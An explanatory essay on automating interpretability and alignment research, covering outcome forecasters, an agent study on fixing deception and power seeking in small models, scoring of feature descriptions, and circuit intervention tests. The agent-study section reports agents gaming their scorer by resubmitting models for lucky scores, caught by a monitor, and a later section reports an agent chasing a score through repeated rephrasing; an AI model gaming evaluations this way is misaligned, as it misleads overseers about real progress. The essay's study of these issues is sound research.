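Even if experts can't judge a hypothesis's promise, a model trained on the outcomes of past experiments might. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a task that has a clear answer. Given two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to break its rules, the forecasting model predicts which one wins on more benchmarks. The team extracted about 6,000 pairs from conference papers for training and another 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one method published after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff.

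Without training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. After training on past outcomes, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. The test presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. This scoring may slightly understate the untrained models' ability, but the improvement from training is still large.

The comparison with people is less solid. On 45 NLP pairs, the system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raised the experts' score to 27. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and, as a group, seem to have had very little idea which method would win.

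A forecaster like this could learn shortcuts, such as always preferring the newer or more complicated method. Wen and colleagues checked for several. Which idea was newer hardly affected accuracy, and neither did attaching a famous lab's name to the losing idea, though the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. They also tried it on 35 unpublished ideas from the execution study, where it got 63.6% right. That is a modest improvement over guessing for very little effort, since a lab that can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would pick the better one about 64 times instead of 50.

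*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on outcomes from public leaderboards matched or beat much larger ones. It suggests using the small models to reward AI agents for good ideas, but doesn't test whether they help anyone choose what to work on.

Neither forecaster transfers easily to interpretability, because both learned from methods that compete on a benchmark. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "understanding", which would exclude much of the field. A similar forecaster for hypotheses about attention heads would need thousands of past hypotheses that had been reliably confirmed or refuted, including the failures that researchers seldom publish. Their forecaster also can't justify its choices. Training GPT-4.1 to reason before it answered left its accuracy at about 48%, so the version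 that works only names a winner. That is enough to rank a queue of experiments, but it doesn't show a researcher why an idea is likely to fail.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Forecasts of which ideas will work matter less when experiments are easy to run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, let agents try about 150 ideas on a typical problem and keep whatever worked. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

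Each problem began with four agents surveying the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted the code to an automatic monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

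share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method's total was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method got zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified. The agents never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

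Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In an early trial on a much stronger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a combined alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model.

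For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten problems and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

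Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea without ever seeing a result, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it doesn't show that a single idea from an agent is better than one from a person. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

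More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, with 30 runs in each group. On one problem, the team also gave each of five agents a different human idea. This made the early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final results were no better.

These agents apparently didn't need a person to tell them where to start. But the agents in every run had read the same human-written literature, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. They relied on that literature heavily, with 98% of the methods for sycophancy following the same basic approach from a 2023 paper. Goodfire expects agents working separately on an open question to take different approaches, which is a good reason to run several at once. In Anthropic's set-up, however, agents could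 read each other's results and were all pursuing the same score, and they mostly converged.

Chen and colleagues then tried to push the agents away from familiar ideas. They measured novelty with language-model judges that could search the web and had to name the earlier papers they compared each method with. The judges rated, on separate scales, how different a method was from existing work and how surprising a researcher would find it. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a method only if a judge gave it more than 60 out of 100 for surprise, but the agent could resubmit any number of times.

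The winning method's judged novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Some of this increase was guaranteed, because the filter rejected anything that its judge found unsurprising. All the judges were Claude models, like the agents, and may have had the same gaps as the agents in their knowledge of earlier work.

On the benchmarks, the filtered run did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. The team also ran an audit called Petri, in which one model generates new situations to try to get another to misbehave. In the audit, the novel method for power seeking was far safer than the ordinary one. The novel method for sycophancy was less safe than the ordinary one and barely safer than the untrained model, despite its better benchmark score. Two problems are too few to show which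 result is typical. A novelty filter can push a search toward methods it would otherwise miss, but it can't determine whether those methods are good.

The winning methods carried over to the hidden benchmarks, apparently because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When agents worked on a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, they closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other tests for the same problem, the winning method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

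Most interpretability hypotheses have no such benchmarks. An agent can test a claim about head 9.9 in minutes, faster than a half-hour training run, but the result is a change in a logit, and someone still has to decide whether that change supports the claim. An agent that tested 150 hypotheses about one head would have 150 sets of measurements and no common score for ranking them.

### How much would a test teach?

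One measure of promise does not need a benchmark. Statisticians calculate how much an experiment can be expected to reduce a researcher's uncertainty about a set of rival hypotheses, and call this the expected information gain. If the rivals have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

*U* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Two equally likely rivals give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is

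gain = *U*(before) − Σ *P*(*o*) *U*(after *o*)

where *o* is a possible outcome, *P*(*o*) is its probability, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

An attention head that copies the recipient's name in sentences about giving may copy names in any sentence, or only when somebody gives something. Suppose a researcher considers these two hypotheses equally likely. To distinguish them, she writes a sentence, much as Haklay's agent did, in which Sarah talks to somebody. She estimates a 90% chance that the head will copy the name if the first hypothesis is right and a 20% chance if the second is.

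Overall, she gives copying a 55% probability. If she sees it, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 82% and her uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 11% and her uncertainty to 0.50 bits. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits. She would learn nothing from another sentence about giving with different names, because both hypotheses predict the same result. A program can run this calculation for thousands of candidate sentences and rank them by expected gain.

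The answer depends on numbers someone has to supply. If the researcher starts 95% sure that the head copies names everywhere, the same experiment yields only 0.09 bits. Two people with different hunches could therefore rank the same experiments differently, and the formula can't determine whose hunch is better. The 90% and the 20% are also guesses, because neither hypothesis specifies exactly how the head should behave in a sentence about talking.

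The list of rival hypotheses matters even more. Perhaps the head really copies any capitalised word. This third hypothesis also predicts copying in the sentence about Sarah, but it isn't on the researcher's list. If she sees copying in three independent sentences, she will calculate a 99% probability for the first hypothesis, although it is wrong. Testing a sentence with a city in place of the name might expose the mistake, but the formula would give that test a low value because both hypotheses on her list are about names.

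In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposes a system that would generate the hypotheses itself. In the paper's example, a doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery, and an agent proposes several mechanisms at different levels of abstraction. A neuron that is active for "patient age 72" might detect age, risk factors or just numbers above 50. The agent would then look for cases where these hypotheses make different predictions, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few, and discard the hypotheses that fail. If no single concept fits, it would try combinations, such as patients who are both elderly and at high risk.

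Barez's proposal ranks hypotheses by how likely they are and how easy they are to test. This is simpler than calculating information gain, but it can produce a different order. A hypothesis that is almost certainly right ranks high, even though testing it may teach very little. That ranking could suit a doctor who needs an answer soon, but a researcher trying to avoid a confident mistake has more reason to run tests for which rival hypotheses predict different results.

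Barez would score the list by its coverage, meaning whether it includes the true mechanism. This is possible only in artificial set-ups, where somebody knows the mechanism in advance. The agenda doesn't report any results yet. A good score would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that an agent can also list the right mechanism in a real model, where it may be one that nobody has described.

A researcher can partly protect herself by reserving some probability, say 20%, for "something else". But to calculate the value of the sentence about Sarah, she needs the probability that the head copies the name if something else is true. "Something else" makes no prediction about Sarah, so she has to make up that number as well.

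## What do automatic scores for descriptions of neurons and features measure?

Hypotheses about single neurons and SAE features are easier to score than those about attention heads because they are usually short descriptions, such as "text about rugby", that imply a prediction about every passage. The feature should be active if the passage is about rugby and inactive otherwise, and a program can run the model and check. Researchers need such a program because a single dictionary can contain more than 100,000 features, too many to check by hand.

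### Predicting activations from a description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, and it became the standard method. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 was active and asked for a description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2 and GPT-4 predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the score is 0.97. A prediction of 0, 1, 0 and 0 would get the same score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

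Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have usually run it only on passages where the feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that these passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for a typical SAE feature, so a good description also has to predict when the feature is inactive. They propose tests that treat the description as a classifier and need less compute.

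In detection, a language model reads the description and a set of passages, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank", but only in passages about rivers. The description "the word 'bank'" picks out the right token, so it can do well in fuzzing. Detection will reveal the mistake if the test includes passages about money that contain "bank".

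Running either test on 100,000 features with an open model cost $600 to $700 at 2024 prices, while the cheapest form of simulation cost $3,600. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched passages of text. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A much cheaper score based on embeddings had a correlation of 0.32.

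This is decent evidence that language models can judge whether a description fits a passage. But a person who sees the same passages can make the same mistake as the judging model. A good fit also doesn't show that the network being studied learned the feature in training, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from networks with random weights.

### Choosing the texts

Suppose a feature is active only on Portuguese text, and a language model describes it as "Romance languages". A test uses 10 Portuguese passages and 10 unrelated English ones. Anyone who follows the description will predict activity on the Portuguese passages and none on the English ones, and get all 20 right. If the test also included 10 Spanish passages, they would get all 10 of those wrong.

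The table shows balanced accuracy for several versions of this test. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of active passages that the description classifies correctly, averaged with the same percentage for inactive passages.

| Inactive passages in the test | Correct on 10 Portuguese passages | Correct on inactive passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
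| 10 English, 10 Spanish | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 Spanish | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 990 English, 10 Spanish | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |

The feature and the description are the same in every row, so the differences in score come from the choice of negatives. The correct description, "Portuguese", would score 100% in all four rows. The two descriptions score the same when all the negatives are English, and their scores barely differ when the negatives are a large random sample with a little Spanish in it.

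The right choice of negatives depends on the purpose. Random sampling measures how often the description will be wrong on ordinary text, but anyone who wants to use the feature to separate Portuguese from Spanish needs plenty of Spanish negatives.

The score also depends on which active passages the test uses. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. A test that used only the strongest activations would not reveal this.

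In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) generate the test from the description itself. A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For a feature that activates only on Portuguese, the description "Romance languages" would probably pass this test too. If the model writes one sentence each in Portuguese, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian, and the other five in English, the Portuguese sentence alone makes the first average higher. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how features behave.

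A stricter standard is that a neuron should be active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this standard to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even for the descriptions with the highest confidence. The description "Romance languages" would also fail if tested on Spanish text.

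### What a statistical guarantee covers

When the test texts are a random sample, statistics can show how far a measured score might be from its true value. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives guarantees of this kind by treating the search for a description as machine learning in reverse, where researchers look for a label that matches part of a network instead of training a network to match a human label.

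The labels come from a fixed list of |*C*| concepts, and the test uses *n* inputs. If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured score of every concept on the list is within

*r* = √[ln(2|*C*| / *δ*) / (2*n*)]

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, *r* is about 0.023. Every measured accuracy is then within 2.3 percentage points of the truth, and the winning concept is at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list. Small tests offer much less assurance. With 20 inputs, even a single description chosen in advance could be off by 30 points.

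AUROC, another common score, is especially hard to estimate precisely for rare concepts. It is the probability that a random input containing the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it. If only one input in a thousand contains the concept, its margin of error is about 32 times as wide as that of accuracy. But accuracy means very little for rare concepts, because the description "never active" is 99.9% accurate for a feature that is active on one input in a thousand.

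The guarantees also require the inputs to be independent random samples from the distribution the researcher cares about, which rules out a handful of Spanish passages chosen to be difficult. The list must contain a good description too. If "Portuguese" is the correct description but the list has "Romance languages" instead, the method can return "Romance languages" as the best match with high confidence.

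Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on many resampled versions of the data and collect the concepts that win most often. Their guarantee that this set probably contains the right concept assumes that the concept is on the list and beats every other by some fixed margin. That margin can be tiny. If one text in a thousand is in a Romance language other than Portuguese, "Portuguese" beats "Romance languages" by only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 concepts on the list, the formula then requires about 21 million texts to guarantee the right choice with 95% confidence.

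Their experiments use image models, and their motivating example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A researcher might label one of its neurons "lung opacity" when the neuron responds to one hospital's markings. If those markings appear on nearly all the images with lung opacity and few others, the labels "lung opacity" and "hospital markings" will get almost the same score. More images from the same source won't help much to distinguish them. Someone has to suspect the markings and find images that have the markings without lung opacity, or lung opacity without the markings.

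### Testing what a feature does to the output

A description can predict when a feature is active without revealing what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model writes about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A description based only on the passages where the feature is active would miss the connection to war.

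To test descriptions against a feature's effects, they hold the feature at a high value while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". Repeating this at four strengths produces 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 by amplifying other features chosen at random. An LLM judge then reads the description and tries to pick the set that matches it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

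For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49% of the descriptions written from active passages. It did so for 55% to 57% of those written from the tokens that a feature makes more likely, depending on the method, and for about 66% of those that used both kinds of evidence. In the test on generated sentences, however, descriptions written from active passages usually beat those based on output tokens.

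Paulo and colleagues found a similar split with their own steering test, whose scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Discarding features with low detection scores would remove some that have clear effects on the output.

Different descriptions of the same feature can pass both kinds of test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 features, one based on passages where the feature was active and the other on output tokens. They used only descriptions that had passed both tests. For 13% of the features, the two descriptions had no clear relation. For example, one description of a feature was about mentions of notable places, organisations and events, while the other was about self-reflection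 and purpose.

The result of the steering test also depends on the other sets of text the judge sees. If amplifying a feature makes the model write Portuguese and the other two sets are in English, the judge will match even the broad description "Romance languages" to the right set. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy, although they reduced the problem by sampling thousands of features.

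Huang and colleagues used interventions for a stricter test of whether the concept affects the model's behaviour through the neuron. They found that GPT-4's most confident descriptions had little or no causal support. Interventions on whole circuits raise further questions because the explanation must also cover how the parts work together.

### Asking agents to find the feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a concept and asking for the feature that best represents it. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese, job advertisements and weather forecasts, with three of the concepts appearing at two different layers. The agent searches a dictionary of 131,072 features from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It writes up to 64 texts at a time, sees which features are active on them and how strongly, and eventually submits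 one feature.

A program compares the submission with a reference feature, called Expert, that the researchers selected in advance. Three scores contribute equally to the overall result.

**Rank** measures how prominent the feature is on texts that express the concept:

Rank = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r* + *r*ₑ)

Here *r* is the submitted feature's average position when the program sorts the whole dictionary by activation, and *r*ₑ is Expert's. A feature as prominent as Expert scores 100, and the maximum score is 200.

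**Activation** measures how well the feature separates eight texts that express the concept from twelve that don't, eight of which are deliberately confusing:

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

**Steering** measures how much of the concept appears in the model's answers to 20 unrelated instructions when the program amplifies the feature:

Steering = 100 × max(0, [*T* − max(*T*₀, *T*ᵣ)] / 4)

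An LLM judge, GPT-4o, rates the presence of the concept from 0 to 4. *T* is the average rating with the feature amplified, *T*₀ is the rating with no intervention, and *T*ᵣ is the rating after an equally large push in a random direction.

Ten agent configurations attempted every task three times. The table shows Expert, the four agents with the highest overall scores, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lowest-scoring agent.

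| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

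The top three agents' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. The agents' best Activation score, 92.91, is close to Expert's 98.92, but their best Steering score is only 31.47, compared with Expert's 57.75. Agents are evidently much better at finding features that accompany a concept than features that produce it.

Some of the searches were impressive. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", found it active on those too, and rejected it because it seemed to detect the letters "cat". But when looking for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 in one run submitted one that was more active on an English translation than on the Portuguese original. Similarly, GLM-5.2 saw that its feature for clinical symptoms was strongly active on a patient history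 that mentioned no symptoms, but dismissed this as negligible.

These gaps are hard to interpret because Expert is itself curated. Tan and colleagues took some reference features from presets on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and selected the rest themselves. They checked those selections on the evaluation texts, so Expert's near-perfect Activation score isn't an independent result.

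In the Portuguese task, the Expert feature is more active on each of the eight Portuguese sentences than on any of the twelve controls, so it scores 100 for Activation. But during its search, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an English passage about the Portuguese language, and the Expert feature reached 33.67 on it, higher than its maximum of 25.4 on the benchmark's Portuguese sentences. Adding this passage to the controls would cut Expert's score from 100 to about 85.

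Sol submitted a different feature, which stayed inactive on the English passage. It also scored 100 for Activation and scored slightly higher than Expert on Steering (88.75 against 85.00). But it responded less strongly to Portuguese, with an average position of 643 in the dictionary against Expert's 13. That gave it a Rank score of 4 and an overall score of 64, compared with 95 for Expert. Someone who wants a reliable Portuguese detector might reasonably prefer Sol's feature.

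The Steering score has a different weakness. It measures how much of the concept appears but doesn't measure damage to the rest of the answer. On the real-estate task, two agent-submitted features scored 90 and 94, while Expert scored 39, but the judge marked 32.5% and 52.5% of the two features' outputs as broken. When GLM-5.2's clinical feature was amplified, the model responded to a request to introduce itself with the medical history of a 32-year-old man. Tan and colleagues report this damage separately, but it doesn't affect the score.

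The judge may also make mistakes, even though it rates every answer twice, without information about which intervention produced it. It should recognise Portuguese easily. For other concepts, it relies on criteria that the researchers wrote. One is that "elegant" or "mysterious" alone doesn't count as evidence of a cat. Tan and colleagues suggest adding human checks and using several judges.

### Working towards the score

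An agent can also use a description score while it works. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several descriptions of a feature over many turns. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activation scores as a training reward.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to improve on Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released for writing and scoring descriptions. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features by hand and found problems with 19. Seven did not mention the feature's effect on the output, which would have explained it better. Another seven were too broad or too narrow, three were hard to read, and two were false. The new agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write test sentences, steer the model and request a score at any point.

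On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model, averaged 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% in detection. The human description scored 59%, although it also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature.

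Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions were better but scored lower because of their detail. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the striking top examples, and these weaker activations tend to be messier. An accurate description therefore needs qualifications, which can make it harder for a language model to apply. This is plausible, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models give lower scores. But the human researchers wrote their descriptions to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, and no independent test established that these descriptions were more accurate. With only 27 features, some of the gap could also come from human mistakes.

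The agent's own behaviour is clearer evidence of a problem. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its description 45 times seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, even though Parkhamchuk and Payne had added it to identify features that mainly affect the output. Steering results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions also became more like Delphi's.

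A high detection or fuzzing score shows that a particular language model can use the description to predict a feature's activity on a chosen set of texts. This is useful for labelling a large dictionary so that people can search it, but it is a poor basis for choosing between accounts of what a feature does. A human researcher described one of the 27 features as anticipating a next token related to applications, and this description scored 55% in detection. Delphi's description of patterns in the input scored 85.5%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that the human had identified the causal mechanism.

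## Do interventions show that an explanation captures the model's real mechanism?

An explanation can match a feature's activity on every test passage and still be wrong about what the model does with the feature. Researchers check this by intervening on the feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. A program can run and score most interventions, so they are the closest thing interpretability has to an automatic test of mechanism. But passing doesn't establish that an explanation is correct, because the score depends on how researchers intervene, and explanations that contradict each other can all pass.

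### What each test replaces

| Test | What researchers replace | What they measure | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One part's activation, with zero, an average or noise | The drop in performance | The behaviour depends on that part |
| Activation patching | One part's activation, with its value on another prompt | The shift towards the other prompt's answer | The part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts |
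| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The performance that remains | The circuit can do most of the task alone |
| Completeness | The same parts in both the circuit and the whole model | The gap between the two | The circuit omits nothing important, such as a backup |
| Minimality | One part of the circuit, often after knocking out others | The change in performance | Every part contributes something |
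| Causal scrubbing | Activations, with those from inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent | The performance that remains | The behaviour doesn't depend on anything the hypothesis ignores |
| Interchange intervention | A variable in a proposed algorithm and the matching activations in the network, with their values on another input | How often the two outputs agree | The activations play the causal role of the variable |

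Completeness is much harder to establish than faithfulness. If *C* is the circuit, *M* the whole model and *F* the average performance, the incompleteness for a set of parts *K* is

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

A circuit is complete if it and the full model perform similarly when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both. This has to hold for every set of parts, and the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form about 67 million sets. Passing on a sample of these sets doesn't prove that the circuit is complete, because a single failure among the rest would prove that it isn't. Minimality is easier to pass, because each part has to matter for only one choice of other parts to remove.

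Backups also complicate ablation. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's necessity as the share of performance lost when researchers ablate it, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when they ablate everything else. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup heads took over, so this measure makes the name movers look almost unnecessary, even though they contribute much of the performance when they are present. According to the survey, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

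Causal scrubbing tests whether a hypothesis leaves out anything the model uses. Suppose a researcher thinks that the S-inhibition heads pass on only which name is repeated and where. Under her hypothesis, sentences that repeat the same name in the same place are equivalent, so she can replace the heads' activations on one with their activations on another. If the model's performance falls, the heads were passing on something else as well. A hypothesis under which few inputs are equivalent passes easily, because the replacements are nearly identical to the originals.

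Interchange interventions test a whole algorithm as an explanation of a network. They are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a correct high-level description of a more complicated system. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and matches each variable to some of the network's activations. She then sets one variable to the value it has on a different input, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree. A score of 100% is supposed to mean that the network implements the algorithm.

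### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Suppose a team measures the logit of the right name minus the logit of "the", and the full model scores 3. The circuit contributes 2 by picking out the right name. A component outside the circuit contributes 1 in every sentence by making all names equally more likely. Setting that component's activation to zero removes its contribution, so the circuit recovers 2 out of 3, or 67%. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the extra 1, so the circuit scores 100%. Both scores are valid, but zero ablation also tests whether the circuit explains why the model gives a name at all, while mean ablation tests only whether it explains which name.

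Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make whenever they measure faithfulness:

1. how finely to divide the network;
2. whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths;
3. which value to substitute;
4. which token positions to change;
5. whether to destroy the signal on a normal prompt or restore it on a corrupted one;
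6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Small, reasonable-looking changes to these choices often led to significantly different scores on published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit.

Some of these differences have clear causes. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head affects everything downstream that reads from it, including connections the explanation doesn't mention. Restoring the circuit's normal activations on a corrupted prompt differs from ablating everything else on a normal one, because the restored signal can leak out through connections outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing can avoid such side effects by treating every path separately, but Miller and colleagues left it out of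 their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that changing the ablation effectively changes the task the circuit has to perform. An automated search will therefore find different "best" circuits under different ablations. Similarly, ACDC succeeded or failed on tiny transformers depending on what it patched in.

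Later work has standardised some of this. Barez and colleagues point to MIB, a 2025 benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on common tasks, and to a 2026 faithfulness score that always lies between 0 and 1. Older scores can exceed 1, for instance when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Standard settings make comparisons between methods fairer, but somebody still has to decide which ablation matches a particular explanation's claim.

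### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

Researchers can patch one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. This is more precise, but it can create an effect that the model never produces by itself.

A hypothetical layer has two activations. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but raising it to 1 would switch the model's answer to "Mary". Other parts of the model determine the name, without any contribution from this layer.

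Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two activations equally. The state for "John" is (−1, 0) and the state for "Mary" is (1, 0). Replacing the diagonal part of the first state with that of the second gives (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, so the model answers "Mary", and the diagonal direction appears to store the name. Patching the two activations separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch changes the answer.

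Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Méloux and colleagues summarise it as a concern about "dormant pathways", which an intervention can activate even though the model doesn't normally use them. The problem matters most for methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for directions where swaps succeed. Because this kind of search rewards large effects, it may well settle on the diagonal.

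Wu and colleagues, who had used DAS, replied in 2024 that its explanations still predict the model's behaviour and let people manipulate it. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute. This seems right but incomplete. The diagonal gives an engineer a way to change the answer, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the model stores the name. A successful swap doesn't show whether a researcher has found where the name is stored or only a way to change the answer.

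### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Even when interventions work as intended, they may not single out one explanation. Exclusive-or is the simplest useful example. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- The overlap formula, "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)", checks whether either input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are.
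- The one-sided formula, "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)", checks for each input alone.

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* and not *b* | *b* and not *a* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output on every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but an intervention on the intermediate values can. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain neuron holds either "*a* or *b*" or "*a* and not *b*". She runs the network on *a* = 1, *b* = 0, but gives the neuron the value it has on *a* = 0, *b* = 1. If the network uses the overlap formula, the output should stay at 1, because "*a* or *b*" is 1 on both inputs. If it uses the one-sided formula, the output should be 0, because "*a* and not *b*" drops from 1 to 0 while "*b*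 and not *a*" stays at 0. The network's actual output rules out one of the two formulas.

This works because she decided in advance what the neuron might stand for. If the neuron could instead hold "*b* and not *a*", the one-sided formula also predicts an output of 1. To rule that out, she has to make the opposite swap and run the network on *a* = 0, *b* = 1 with the neuron's value from *a* = 1, *b* = 0. Every additional way of matching variables to activations gives a wrong formula another chance to pass.

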